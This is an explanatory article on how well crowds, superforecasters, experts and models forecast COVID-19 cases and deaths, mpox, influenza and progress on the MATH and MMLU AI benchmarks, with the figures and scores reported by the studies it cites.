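WHO's slides show 115 deaths in China in one day that week. If 115 people had died every day until June, the total would have been about 13,900. The ranges therefore made sense only if the epidemic was about to fade. WHO had counted 5,392 deaths by 14 March and 6,606 by 16 March. The question closed in its top range on 15 March, 78 days early.

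This question had 480 forecasters. Someone who expected 6,000 deaths would have put their probability on "more than 5,500" and earned the same score as someone who expected 600,000. The listed ranges may also have influenced which numbers forecasters considered plausible, though nobody tested this with a second set of ranges.

The same thing happened with British cases. When Good Judgment Open's *How many confirmed cases of COVID-19 will have been reported* (2020) opened on 26 March, the United Kingdom had 8,081 cases. The top range for 1 June was "more than 145,000", 18 times as many, and the count reached it by 26 April. A follow-up question on Good Judgment Open opened on 17 April, when the count was 98,480, and covered cases up to 30 June. The organisers had raised the ranges and British growth had slowed, so the final count fell in a range with an upper limit, 260,000 to 340,000, about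 three times the opening count.

### Numerical forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus let users spread their probability over a continuous scale, which avoids the problem of fixed ranges. In Metaculus' *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus outside of China* (2020), 83 people forecast the count that Johns Hopkins University would publish for 2 March. The final median was 7,847, and the middle half of the crowd's distribution ran from 6,376 to 9,447. The outcome was 9,171, above the median but inside this range. The median was too low by about one day's growth at the early March pace.

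This result is much better than Good Judgment's, but the task was much easier, because the figures are from the crowd's last forecast before the question closed on 1 March, one day before the count. Metaculus also computes a baseline score, which compares the crowd with a forecast that treats all values on the scale as equally likely, averaged over the whole time a question was open. The crowd scored −13.9, worse than that forecast, so its earlier predictions must have been poor.

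By late March the crowd's forecasts could also be too high. On the Metaculus question *How many total confirmed cases of novel coronavirus will be reported* (ignorance.prior, 2020), the final crowd forecast for cases in the Americas by 27 March was 98,700, which was 22% above the outcome of 81,137.

### A weekly panel of American disease modellers

For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed researchers who build or interpret models of infectious disease, in 13 consecutive weeks from 18 February to 11 May 2020. Forty-one experts took part, about 19 in a typical week. At first each expert gave a smallest, most likely and largest value, and from 13 April they divided probability among ranges of weekly case counts. McAndrew and Reich turned each answer into a probability distribution and averaged the distributions with equal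 weights, a method called a linear pool.

Every week the experts forecast the total number of US cases at the end of that week. In the first four surveys the pool's median was on average 51% too low, even though the forecasts were for less than a week ahead. In the fifth survey, on 16 and 17 March, 18 experts also forecast the total for 29 March. Their average forecast was 20,000, according to the online magazine UnHerd. The official count was 122,653, and another count, which McAndrew and Reich later used, was 139,061, so the average forecast was too low by a factor of six or seven.

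The panel's 80% intervals were also too low. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports that the interval for 29 March was 10,500 to 81,500. The outcome was above that range and above the highest value that 15 of the 18 experts had thought possible. For 22 March, only days after the survey, the interval was 7,061 to 24,180 and the outcome was 33,404.

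Fifteen of the 18 experts missed, but according to a correction in *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts*, this doesn't show that they were overconfident. The experts were all forecasting the same number from the same news, so their errors were not independent, and the result is closer to one bad miss than to 15. Even well-calibrated experts will sometimes nearly all miss together.

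A week later the experts forecast the total for 29 March again. Hot Air's *Experts polled two weeks ago badly underestimated* (2020) reports that their consensus was 117,000, 16% below the count of 139,000. Part of the improvement came from forecasting five or six days ahead instead of about 12. The first forecast was too low by about 2.8 doublings, or 0.22 per day of the forecast horizon, and the second by about 0.25 doublings, or 0.05 per day. The experts' error in the growth rate therefore fell to about a fifth.

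From the fifth survey onwards the pool's error averaged only 2.5%, but this overstates the accuracy because forecasts that were too high cancel those that were too low. The fifth survey's forecast was far too low. McAndrew and Reich link the improvement to the weekly feedback that experts received from 9 March. But the epidemic also slowed in April, and a running total that grows by a small fraction each week is easy to forecast. The answer format also changed partway through. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell how much the feedback helped.

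Combining the forecasts helped. In each of the first five surveys, the median expert predicted weekly cases less well than an "unskilled" forecast that spread its probability evenly between the lowest and highest values anyone had named. But the combined forecast ranked in the better half of all forecasts on 36 of 44 questions, and its 90% interval contained the weekly case count in all 13 surveys. Averaging different people's distributions produces a wide distribution, which covers more outcomes. Giving more weight to experts with better records did not improve the combined forecast significantly, because no expert was consistently good.

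### Deaths in 2020 and forecasts under stated policies

The same experts did better on a question with a much longer horizon. In five surveys between 16 March and 4 May, they forecast US deaths from COVID-19 by the end of 2020. The pool's central forecasts ranged from 150,000 to more than 250,000. The COVID Tracking Project, which compiled state reports, counted 336,802 deaths, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later put the total at 379,705. The central forecasts were all too low, but every interval contained the Tracking Project's count. On 16 March the pool gave a 45% probability to more than 250,000 deaths.

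Fewer than 100 people in the United States had died by then, so the panel's estimate of 195,000 deaths anticipated nearly 11 of the almost 12 doublings that occurred. It was still too low by more than 140,000 deaths. The experts understood that the epidemic could become enormous, even though they forecast 20,000 cases for 29 March in the same survey. A model that the federal government used in late March predicted fewer deaths, 81,000, and an end to the outbreak by early August.

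Forecasts of deaths also depend on what governments will do. In the last three surveys, McAndrew and Reich tried to remove this uncertainty by asking experts to forecast average daily cases in Georgia, Texas and Washington some weeks ahead, both if the state loosened its restrictions and if it did not. The errors were 18%, 23% and 5% under the assumption closer to what each state did, and 75%, 54% and 76% under the other. Much of the error in an ordinary forecast could therefore come from guessing the policy wrongly. With this method, someone still has to judge afterwards which assumption came true, and this was unclear in Georgia, which extended its stay-at-home order only for people at high risk.

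### Experts and the public in the United Kingdom

Recchia and colleagues surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020, nearly all between the 7th and 12th. The experts were statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians, epidemiologists and virologists who responded on social media. Everyone forecast four quantities for the end of the year and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. The researchers also gave the public a numeracy test and analysed the top-scoring quarter separately.

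| Quantity at the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Median of the most numerate public | Median of the whole public | Experts whose range contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 36% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | 40% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 42% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 57% |

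Well-calibrated ranges would have contained the outcome on an average of three of the four questions. The experts' ranges contained it on an average of 1.8 questions, compared with 0.7 for the most numerate members of the public and 0.5 for the whole public. The experts' forecasts were closer than the public's on every question, but their median forecast for deaths was only 40% of the actual number.

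The public underestimated infections about 25-fold but overestimated the worldwide death rate 11-fold. A simple explanation is that people worked from confirmed cases, which WHO put at 98,480 for the United Kingdom on 16 April. Anyone who took this as roughly the number of infections would underestimate infections and overestimate the share of infected people who die. Experts knew that most infections went undetected, so both their estimates were much closer.

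The four outcomes are not independent tests, because Recchia and colleagues calculated the number of infections by dividing deaths by an estimated death rate. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. CIDRAP's *Experts' COVID predictions imperfect but better than public's* quotes the lead researcher as saying that many media commentators have relevant expertise but not the most relevant kind. The results describe the quick, unprepared opinions of people with relevant jobs, and official advisers may do better.

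Experts sometimes overestimate epidemics. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola epidemic, in which only 37% were between half and one and a half times the actual number of deaths. Four of seven best-case forecasts were still higher than the final toll. Experts who had seen these overestimates had some reason to be cautious when forecasting COVID-19.

### Spread and testing

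Most of these questions concerned reported cases, which depend on how many people are infected and on how many of them get a positive test. If infections double every dᵢ days and the share that tests detect doubles every dₛ days, reported cases double every d days, where

1/d = 1/dᵢ + 1/dₛ

Suppose infections double every 4 days and the share of infections detected by testing doubles every 6 days. Reported cases then double every 2.4 days. A forecaster who knows exactly how fast the disease spreads but ignores the growth in testing expects reported cases to double every 4 days, and after 12 days this forecast is too low by a factor of four.

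US testing grew seven to ten times while the panel was forecasting, from 10,000–15,000 tests a day around 17 March to 100,000 a day on 29 March, according to Hot Air. Reported US cases rose from 987 on 12 March to 7,087 on 19 March, and half of those 7,087 were reported in the last 24 hours. The proportional increase in testing is about as large as the error in the experts' forecast of 20,000 cases, so it could explain much of that error. The similarity doesn't prove that it did, because extra tests usually go to people who are less ill and fewer of them are positive, so cases do not rise in proportion to tests.

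The experts also misjudged how much disease was spreading undetected. In seven surveys from March to April, the panel estimated that between 6% and 16% of US infections had been confirmed as cases. Three of four reconstructions of the epidemic made in early 2021 found far more infections than the panel had estimated. Their figures for early March were 100 to 1,000 times higher than the panel's, but by late April the two were roughly in line. The reconstructions are uncertain too, but an error this large is hard to explain by a wrong guess about future laboratory capacity.

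Testing in the United States doesn't explain the failure on the 200,000-case question. If the US count had stayed at 987 after 12 March, the world total on 19 March would still have been about 203,700. Italy and Spain alone added almost 35,000 cases that week.

Deaths help show whether the disease was really spreading, because hospitals are more likely to test people who are dying than people who have a cough. Outside China, WHO counted 267 deaths by 5 March, 1,440 by 12 March and 5,536 by 19 March. Deaths grew more than fivefold in the first week and almost fourfold in the second, while cases roughly tripled in each. Deaths lag infections by some weeks, and health services missed some deaths, so the two series are not exactly comparable. Still, if more testing had been the main reason for the rise in cases, deaths should have risen more slowly than cases. The disease was really spreading,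 which is also why the Good Judgment Open ranges for deaths were too low.

### Forecasts from spring 2020 onwards

Good Judgment's supporters argue that superforecasters learned quickly. *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* (Law, 2020) reports Tetlock's view that experts had been very good at warning of the danger but might be "less adept at adapting nimbly" as the crisis developed. A Good Judgment executive told Law that the company's forecasters were especially good at predicting how people and governments would behave. *The superforecasting guide to accurately predicting the coronavirus* (Axios, August 2020) credits superforecasters with an "uncanny knack" for predicting events, including the course of the pandemic.

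Part of this praise rests on the 200,000-case question, where Law counts the forecast of 100,000 to 200,000 cases as a success because the total passed 200,000 only one day before the deadline. This is reasonable for the early February forecast, made when China had reported about 24,000 cases and the superforecasters already expected at least a fourfold rise, but not for the 96% probability they gave the same range in early March, when much less time was left and cases outside China were tripling every week.

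Good Judgment chose the four case studies in its *Superforecasting Post-COVID Reopening* (2022), which cover the return of American professional sport, the reopening of Disney's Magic Kingdom, the German football league and the Tokyo Olympics. The organisers of these events decided when to reopen, and none of the outcomes grew exponentially. Success on these questions supports the claim that superforecasters are good at predicting decisions, but is little evidence of whether they had learned to forecast growth.

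Better evidence comes from comparing forecasts of the same weekly case counts. A commenter on *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts* reported that by late April or May, generalists on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open usually beat the expert surveys one week ahead. Since policy changes could barely affect the count within a week, the commenter concluded that the generalists had a better idea of how many people were already infected. But the evidence was thin. In the first survey to include Metaculus forecasts, the experts came out slightly ahead, and the generalists regained the lead only as more results came in.

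The experts did better on the longer horizon. On 4 and 5 May, the panel's median forecast for US deaths in 2020 was 256,000 and the Metaculus median was 197,000, both too low. Both intervals contained the outcome, but the panel's 80% interval (118,000 to 1.2 million) was much wider than the one from Metaculus (120,000 to 460,000).

Some superforecasters had responded to the early failures by admitting more uncertainty. On 25 March, when the United States recorded its 1,000th death, the superforecaster Tom Liptay predicted the country's total for 13 April. According to UnHerd, his best estimate was 12,000, with an 80% interval of 3,000 to 50,000. The actual total was 22,108, almost twice his best estimate but within the interval.

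## Repeated epidemic forecasts by crowds, experts and models

Most forecasts from early 2020 answered one-off questions, so luck strongly affected how good they looked. From October 2020, several research groups asked people to forecast the same epidemic every week or month, using epidemic modellers' formats and deadlines, and scored the people and the models together. The studies cover whole waves, including the weeks when case numbers were falling.

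### The four comparisons

For *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues built a web application in which people forecast weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, from 12 October 2020 to 1 March 2021. They averaged the answers into a crowd forecast and compared it with an ensemble of the other models in the German and Polish Forecast Hub, of which there were five on average. Thirty-two people took part, and 17 described themselves as experts in forecasting or epidemiology. A typical crowd forecast combined only six people's answers, and most participants dropped out after one submission. The two people who forecast every week were both authors of the study.

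*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* describes a follow-up between 24 May and 16 August 2021 that used small cash prizes, a leaderboard and weekly reminders. Ninety people took part, including 21 self-described experts, and about 17 forecast in a typical week. The average participant still forecast in fewer than 3 of the 13 weeks, and the researchers made 22% of the forecasts. Participants could forecast case numbers directly or forecast how many people each infected person would infect, which a model converted into case numbers. The researchers compared the crowd forecast with the European Forecast Hub's ensemble, but the two were not fully separate because the crowd forecast was one of the roughly nine models in the ensemble.

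In the United States, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022), in *Chimeric forecasting*, ran monthly surveys on two existing platforms, Metaculus from January to June 2021 and Good Judgment Open from February. They asked for national weekly COVID-19 cases and deaths two or three weeks ahead, and compared the forecasts of 68 Metaculus users and 323 Good Judgment Open users with those of 46 models from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022), in *Aggregating Human Judgment Probabilistic Predictions of Coronavirus Disease 2019 Transmission*, analysed a wider set of questions from the same surveys, including hospital admissions and vaccinations, with 404 participants.

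The fourth study took place during the first wave of the fast-spreading Omicron variant. For *Utility of human judgment ensembles during times of pandemic uncertainty*, Venkatramanan, Cambeiro and colleagues (2022) worked with the Virginia Department of Health and ran six rounds of questions on Metaculus between November 2021 and March 2022, including some that called for forecasts eight weeks ahead. In total, 129 users made 8,355 forecasts on 60 questions.

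### Scores for cases and deaths

The table shows the crowd's average error divided by the model ensemble's, so a number below 1 means the crowd did better. The European figures are for forecasts two weeks ahead, and the American ones are mostly for two or three weeks ahead.

| Study | Measure of error | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland, 2020–21 | Weighted interval score | 0.89 | 1.26 |
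| United Kingdom, 2021 | Weighted interval score | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Weighted interval score on the log scale | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| United States, 2021 | Average percentage error | 1.02 | 0.7 |

The crowds and the ensembles were within 10% of each other, except in the German and Polish results and the American result for deaths. In Virginia, the crowd's median percentage error on cases was comparable to the US ensemble's up to four weeks ahead. The American results come from six forecasts of cases and six of deaths, and the British results from 13 of each, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

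The crowd's lead on cases in Germany and Poland held at all four horizons. Bosse and colleagues found that a few very bad forecasts dominated the average scores, and the crowd did well mainly by avoiding them. The model ensemble may also have been easier to beat than its American counterpart. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found that the Hub's ensemble did not clearly outperform the single models over the first ten weeks. By contrast, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models of US deaths over 79 weeks and found that the ensemble beat every model that contributed to it.

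Models have an advantage in forecasting deaths because people who die of COVID-19 usually appear in the case counts weeks earlier. A model can multiply recent cases by the share of patients who die and shift the result forward by a few weeks. Bosse and colleagues tested a simple model of this kind. It was more accurate than the crowd one and two weeks ahead but less accurate three and four weeks ahead, when it increasingly depended on forecasts of cases instead of reported cases. They suggested that people may be good at foreseeing trends that are hard to model but poor at judging the exact relationship between cases and deaths.

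The later studies don't clearly support this explanation. The American crowd had an average error of 7% for deaths, compared with the ensemble's 10%. In the United Kingdom, people's direct forecasts of deaths, made without the intermediate model, had 0.89 times the ensemble's error. The relationship between cases and deaths was changing there as vaccination spread and the Delta variant took over, which may have removed some of the models' advantage. After cases peaked in July, the crowd and the ensemble both predicted that deaths would fall, but deaths kept rising.

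People's forecasts were more accurate when combined. The American crowd's median was closer to the truth than 62% of the individual forecasts. Individual people had worse average scores than individual models in five of the six surveys of cases, but the combined human and model forecasts were about equally good. By the Hub's deadline, the average human forecaster had also missed 71% of the possible forecasts, compared with 34% for the average model.

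Expertise made a small difference. In the British study, an ensemble of self-described experts had a 6% higher error for cases than the full crowd, and an ensemble of non-experts had a 7% higher error. The experts' 90% intervals contained 10 of 13 case counts, compared with 7 for the non-experts. The non-experts did better than the experts on deaths when forecasts were scored on the log scale.

### Intervals that were too narrow

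The crowds were often close to the truth but much too confident. In Germany and Poland, the crowd's 90% intervals for cases contained 55% of outcomes two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. Its 50% intervals contained only 5% of outcomes four weeks ahead. People widened their intervals only slightly for longer horizons, although their errors grew quickly. In the United Kingdom, the 90% intervals of the crowd and of the model ensemble each contained 69% of case counts two weeks ahead. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025) also found that experts gave narrower predictions than a simple statistical model did.

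Models were not reliably better calibrated. The largest evaluation, *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020-2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024), scored about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases that 24 teams made one to four weeks ahead between August 2020 and December 2021. When cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes. Over the whole period, most models still beat a naive baseline, and ensembles did better than other approaches.

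Deaths were easier to forecast than cases. In the British study, the model ensemble's 90% intervals contained all 13 outcomes, and the crowd's contained 10. In Germany and Poland, intervals for deaths also remained reliable at longer horizons, whereas those for cases became less reliable.

### Too low on the way up, too high after the peak

In October 2020, as cases rose in Germany, the crowd and the Hub's ensemble both forecast too few. When cases peaked in November, both forecast far too many, and when cases rose again in December, both forecast too few again. In the United Kingdom, both forecast too few cases in early summer 2021 and severely overestimated them for three weeks after the peak on 17 July.

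In Virginia, too, the Metaculus forecasts of cases were mostly too low between November and mid-January, especially those made four and eight weeks ahead, and so were most forecasts of the peak's height. From mid-January to March, most forecasts were too high, and the crowd also overestimated how many cases would remain at the next low point. In the American surveys, the crowd's forecast for late January 2021, after the winter peak, was 58% too high, or about 620,000 cases in one week.

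The Virginia forecasts give some clues about why people forecast too low. In December, when Omicron was taking over, the four- and eight-week forecasts stayed close to the latest count instead of continuing the exponential growth. The crowd could also only forecast within ranges that Venkatramanan and colleagues had set in advance, and in the third round actual cases rose above the upper limit. But the limit explains only part of the error, because the crowd's median was noticeably below it until the last few days.

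Forecasters also learned quickly that the variant was spreading fast. On a separate set of questions, their expected date for Omicron to become dominant in the United States moved from mid-March to December within weeks. On 20 December, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Omicron had caused 73% of infections in the week to 18 December. Many forecasters objected that this was implausible given the variant's growth rate, and the agency later revised the estimate to 22.5%. The crowd still underestimated Omicron's growth advantage over Delta, with a final estimate of 30% against an actual figure of 37%.

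The crowd predicted the timing of the peak more accurately, partly by luck. From the first round, before Omicron was widely known, it expected cases to peak in mid-January because they had peaked then the winter before. Cases peaked on 13 January. In the last round, the crowd expected cases to keep falling and missed the next wave, caused by later Omicron subvariants.

Trend damping can produce errors in both directions. Suppose weekly cases in a wave are 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 40,000, 50,000, 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000. Three forecasters each predict cases two weeks ahead. One repeats the latest count, another continues the last week's growth or decline in full, and the third damps the trend, continuing it at half the rate, measured in doublings.

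| Forecast made in | Cases that week | Actual cases two weeks later | No change | Half the trend | Full trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 2, rising | 10,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Week 4, just before the peak | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Week 6, falling | 40,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 32,000 | 25,600 |

The forecaster who continues half the trend is too low by a factor of two in week 2, then too high by a factor of two in week 4 and 3.2 in week 6. The forecaster who continues the full trend is exactly right in week 2 but four times too high in week 4. That forecast is still too high in week 6, because the decline is still speeding up.

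Which forecast does best depends on the scoring scale. Over these three forecasts, the average error in cases is 20,000 for no change, about 27,000 for half the trend and about 45,000 for the full trend. Measured in doublings, the order is reversed, with average errors of 1.33, 1.23 and 1.12. In the British study, the model ensemble similarly scored better than the crowd on the natural scale but worse on the log scale, because it forecast fewer cases.

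A group's average bias therefore depends on which weeks a study covers. In Germany and Poland, the crowd overestimated cases on average at the longer horizons, although its forecasts were too low throughout October. The studies support the claim that forecasts made while cases are accelerating are usually too low, but they don't show that people always underestimate epidemics.

### Whether the models made the same errors

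Models made much the same errors as people. In all six American surveys, the median forecasts of cases by the crowd and by the models erred in the same direction. If their errors had been unrelated, and each equally likely to be high or low, this would have happened about once in 64 times. In Virginia, both the US ensemble and the crowd underestimated the Omicron surge, and after the peak the ensemble's intervals were wider than the crowd's. Lopez and colleagues found that models generally did worst when cases were rising or falling rapidly.

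Many models forecast too low in the same weeks as people did, even though computers compound growth rates correctly. This makes exponential growth bias a less convincing explanation of the human errors. A more plausible one is that both people and models lacked information about when a wave would speed up or turn. However, the two sets of forecasts may not be independent. People could look up published model forecasts before answering, and modellers often adjust a model until its output looks plausible to them, which can bring human expectations about growth into the model.

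One model in the German and Polish study was close to pure trend extrapolation. It estimated how many people each infected person was infecting and assumed that this number would stay the same. It followed the exponential phases slightly better than the crowd or the ensemble, but it overshot badly when the trend changed, and its error for cases two weeks ahead was 1.40 times the ensemble's. Human forecasters adjusted fastest after the November peak in Germany, possibly because they knew about the partial lockdown announced on 2 November and the stricter testing rules that followed on 11 November. A model that uses only case counts can't take such announcements into account.

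Forecasts of hospital admissions, occupancy and deaths in England during the Omicron waves followed a different pattern. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* reports that the combined projections matched the data best while the epidemic was steadily growing or declining, and worst around peaks and troughs. Many people enter hospital days after infection, so models of admissions can use earlier signs of growth that models of cases lack. In both results, the main difficulty was a change in the trend.

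Models have sometimes correctly forecast a rise while total cases were still falling. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that an Australian ensemble did this for two later Omicron subvariants, but forecast the first Omicron peak one to two weeks too late.

### Good Judgment's review of its own forecasts

Good Judgment's superforecasters answered more than 40 questions about COVID-19 that closed between March 2020 and August 2021. The topics included cases, hospital admissions, deaths, vaccines, government stimulus and the return to normal life. In its 2022 review, Good Judgment scored only nine of the questions, none of them about the size of the epidemic. The company explained that many others were already forecasting cases and deaths, while few were forecasting the return to normal life.

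The superforecasters' Brier scores on the nine questions averaged about 0.10, and eight were below 0.2. Good Judgment's version of the score runs from 0 to 2, so a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5, instead of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. The best scores, both 0.007, were for the reopening of New York City's schools and the return of American professional sport. The worst, 0.298, was for the return of spectators to German football, which happened a month after Chancellor Angela Merkel ruled it out.

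Three of the questions were numerical, covering passenger traffic at Los Angeles and London airports and the volume of US airport security checks. Scores on these questions ranged from 0.083 to 0.151. For Los Angeles, the superforecasters rated the correct range most likely on only 57% of days.

The company was assessing its own product and chose which questions to publish. It also compared its forecasters with statements in the press, not with other forecasters scored on the same questions. The American surveys provide independent evidence on case counts, but they cover Good Judgment Open users in general, not superforecasters specifically.

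### Mpox and influenza

In May 2022, mpox, a viral disease formerly called monkeypox, began spreading in many countries where it had not been common. Metaculus posted its first questions within two weeks of the first case reported in London. Published model forecasts often took longer. For example, *Evaluating the forecasting performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks* reports weekly forecasts first issued in late July.

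*Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 1,275 forecasts by 442 Metaculus users. Five questions asked for numbers: how many cases Europe, the United States and Canada would each have by 1 July, how many US states would have a case by then, and how many countries would have one by 31 July. A sixth asked whether WHO would declare an international emergency. The typical individual forecast was too low throughout on all five numerical questions, except in Canada, where forecasts became slightly too high in the last two days.

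The researchers also combined the forecasts with equal weights and compared them with three simple models. One repeated the latest count, another projected an approximately linear trend, and a third projected exponential growth. Although people underestimated the outbreak, the crowd beat all three models from two to eight weeks ahead. The model that repeated the latest count did better than the crowd one week ahead. The researchers did not intend the models as serious forecasts of mpox, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the crowd would have done against a good epidemic model.

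Individual forecasts tended to follow the latest published count. For the three questions about cases, the value a forecaster considered most likely had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.76 with that count when the deadline was one to three weeks away, and 0.34 to 0.43 when it was four to six weeks away. In a growing outbreak, forecasts that stay near the latest count are too low.

The format may have accidentally compensated for this. On the case questions, forecasters drew their probability curves on a log scale, where a curve that looks symmetrical gives a lot of probability to very large numbers. The combined forecasts therefore included high outcomes that many people may not have intended, and this improved their scores. The forecasts also gave probability to impossible values. A week before the deadline, Canada had already reported 260 cases, but the crowd gave a 10% chance to a total of 38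 or fewer. Metaculus did not let users assign zero probability to such values. The researchers didn't ask the same question on both a log and a linear scale, so the effect of the format remains uncertain.

WHO declared mpox an international emergency on 23 July. For the three weeks before, the crowd had put the probability at about 40%, so it did not anticipate the decision.

In *Chimeric Forecasting*, McAndrew and Lechmanik (2024) collected 696 human forecasts of when hospital admissions would peak in ten large US states during the 2023–24 influenza season, and how high the peak would be. A model that used these forecasts together with hospital data predicted the peaks about as well as the people did, or better.

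## AI benchmark tournaments begun between 2019 and 2022

Between 2019 and 2022, several organisations asked forecasters how fast the best scores on AI benchmarks would rise. A record score cannot fall, whereas case counts fall after the peak of a wave, and forecasters who underestimated them on the way up often overestimated them afterwards. The best-known results concern two benchmarks: MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics contests for strong high-school students, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level.

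MMLU and MATH both looked hard when researchers released them. In September 2020 most models scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing, and the best, GPT-3, scored 44%. In January 2021 the best score on MATH was about 7%, while computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%, according to a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

Both benchmarks are now saturated and mainly of historical interest. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, close to the 89.8% treated as expert level in the same post. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that training data for AI models has included questions from widely used benchmarks.

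### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor whose research group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probability forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people forecast what the best scores on four benchmarks would be on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Anyone could sign up, so the result is closer to a crowd forecast, although Planned Obsolescence calls the participants superforecasters.

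| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, and the other two fell inside. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. Forecasters expected the odds of a correct answer to about double within a year, but they rose almost 14-fold. The 2022 score was close to the 52% that forecasters had expected for 2025, after 21% in 2023 and 31% in 2024. On MMLU, they expected the odds to rise by a factor of 1.7, and the actual factor was 2.6. Forecasters moderately misjudged the speed of progress on MMLU, but they had not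 anticipated anything like the progress on MATH.

The size of this miss depended on the date of a single release. Google published Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, on the day the question was due to resolve, and it scored 50.3%. The best score before that was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if Google had waited a day. Forecasters would still have missed by a wide margin on the next question, because in 2021 they had expected a score of 21% in June 2023 and the actual score was 69.6%.

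Little of the evidence available in 2021 pointed to such a jump. Researchers had tried few methods on MATH, and its creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, concluding that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. But scores on new benchmarks had jumped suddenly before. On LAMBADA, an older test of language understanding, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. A forecaster who looked at several such histories would have had reason to give more probability to very high scores, even without knowing which method would produce them.

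The contest's forecasters may also have been careless because the average payout was only about $20 per question. Hypermind also limited how wide a forecast could be. To get a second forecast without these problems, Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI. They predicted the best MATH score in 2026, using a tool that allowed any distribution, and put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile. The model reached that score in 2022, so better-paid and more skilled forecasters had also expected much slower progress.

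In 2021, Steinhardt was surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he thought most machine-learning researchers expected even less progress than he did. Someone had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. This is weak evidence of how domain experts would have forecast, since almost none of them had written down a number.

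### The second round, June 2023

By the summer of 2022, people who followed the subject knew about Minerva, and the forecasts for June 2023 were much better. On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt published probability distributions for the scores on MATH and MMLU. A crowd on Metaculus had forecast the same scores, and the Hypermind contest took new forecasts until 14 August. The results were 86.4% on MMLU, from GPT-4, and 69.6% on MATH, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics.

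The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, so his median was slightly too high. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile, so his median there was too low. Both results were well within the range he expected. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were similar to his but slightly higher. Steinhardt judged the crowd a little more accurate than himself because he had underestimated MMLU by more than he had overestimated MATH.

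Hypermind's forecasters did very well on MATH. Their distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's but still contained the result. On MMLU, the result again fell far outside their distribution. Their median in July 2022 was 72.5%, which implied that the odds of a correct answer would rise by about a quarter in a year. The odds had risen by a factor of 2.6 in the previous year and rose by a factor of about 3 in the next. Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining two existing models would give 74.2%, which was above Hypermind's median. The forecasters had time to read this before the deadline, but their final forecast was still much too low.

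The errors also depended on the resolution rules. The paper that reported the 69.6% score contained a method that scored about 10 points higher, but it used training data that the rules did not allow. If the rules had permitted that data, Steinhardt's median would probably have been too low on MATH as well. In August 2023, after the deadline, researchers reported 84.3% for GPT-4 when it could write and run code. The rules excluded such tools because a program that tries every answer can solve some contest problems without much mathematical reasoning.

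A participant in the Hypermind contest later wrote that they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Forecasters without such access had to estimate the abilities of a model that already existed but had not been announced. Better reasoning about growth rates would not have removed that uncertainty, but wider probability distributions would have allowed for it.

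### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It asked superforecasters and domain experts mainly about threats to humanity, such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Some of its 172 questions, including ones about AI benchmarks, would resolve within a few years. Of the 169 participants, 80 were in one group and 89 in the other, but sources disagree on which group was larger.

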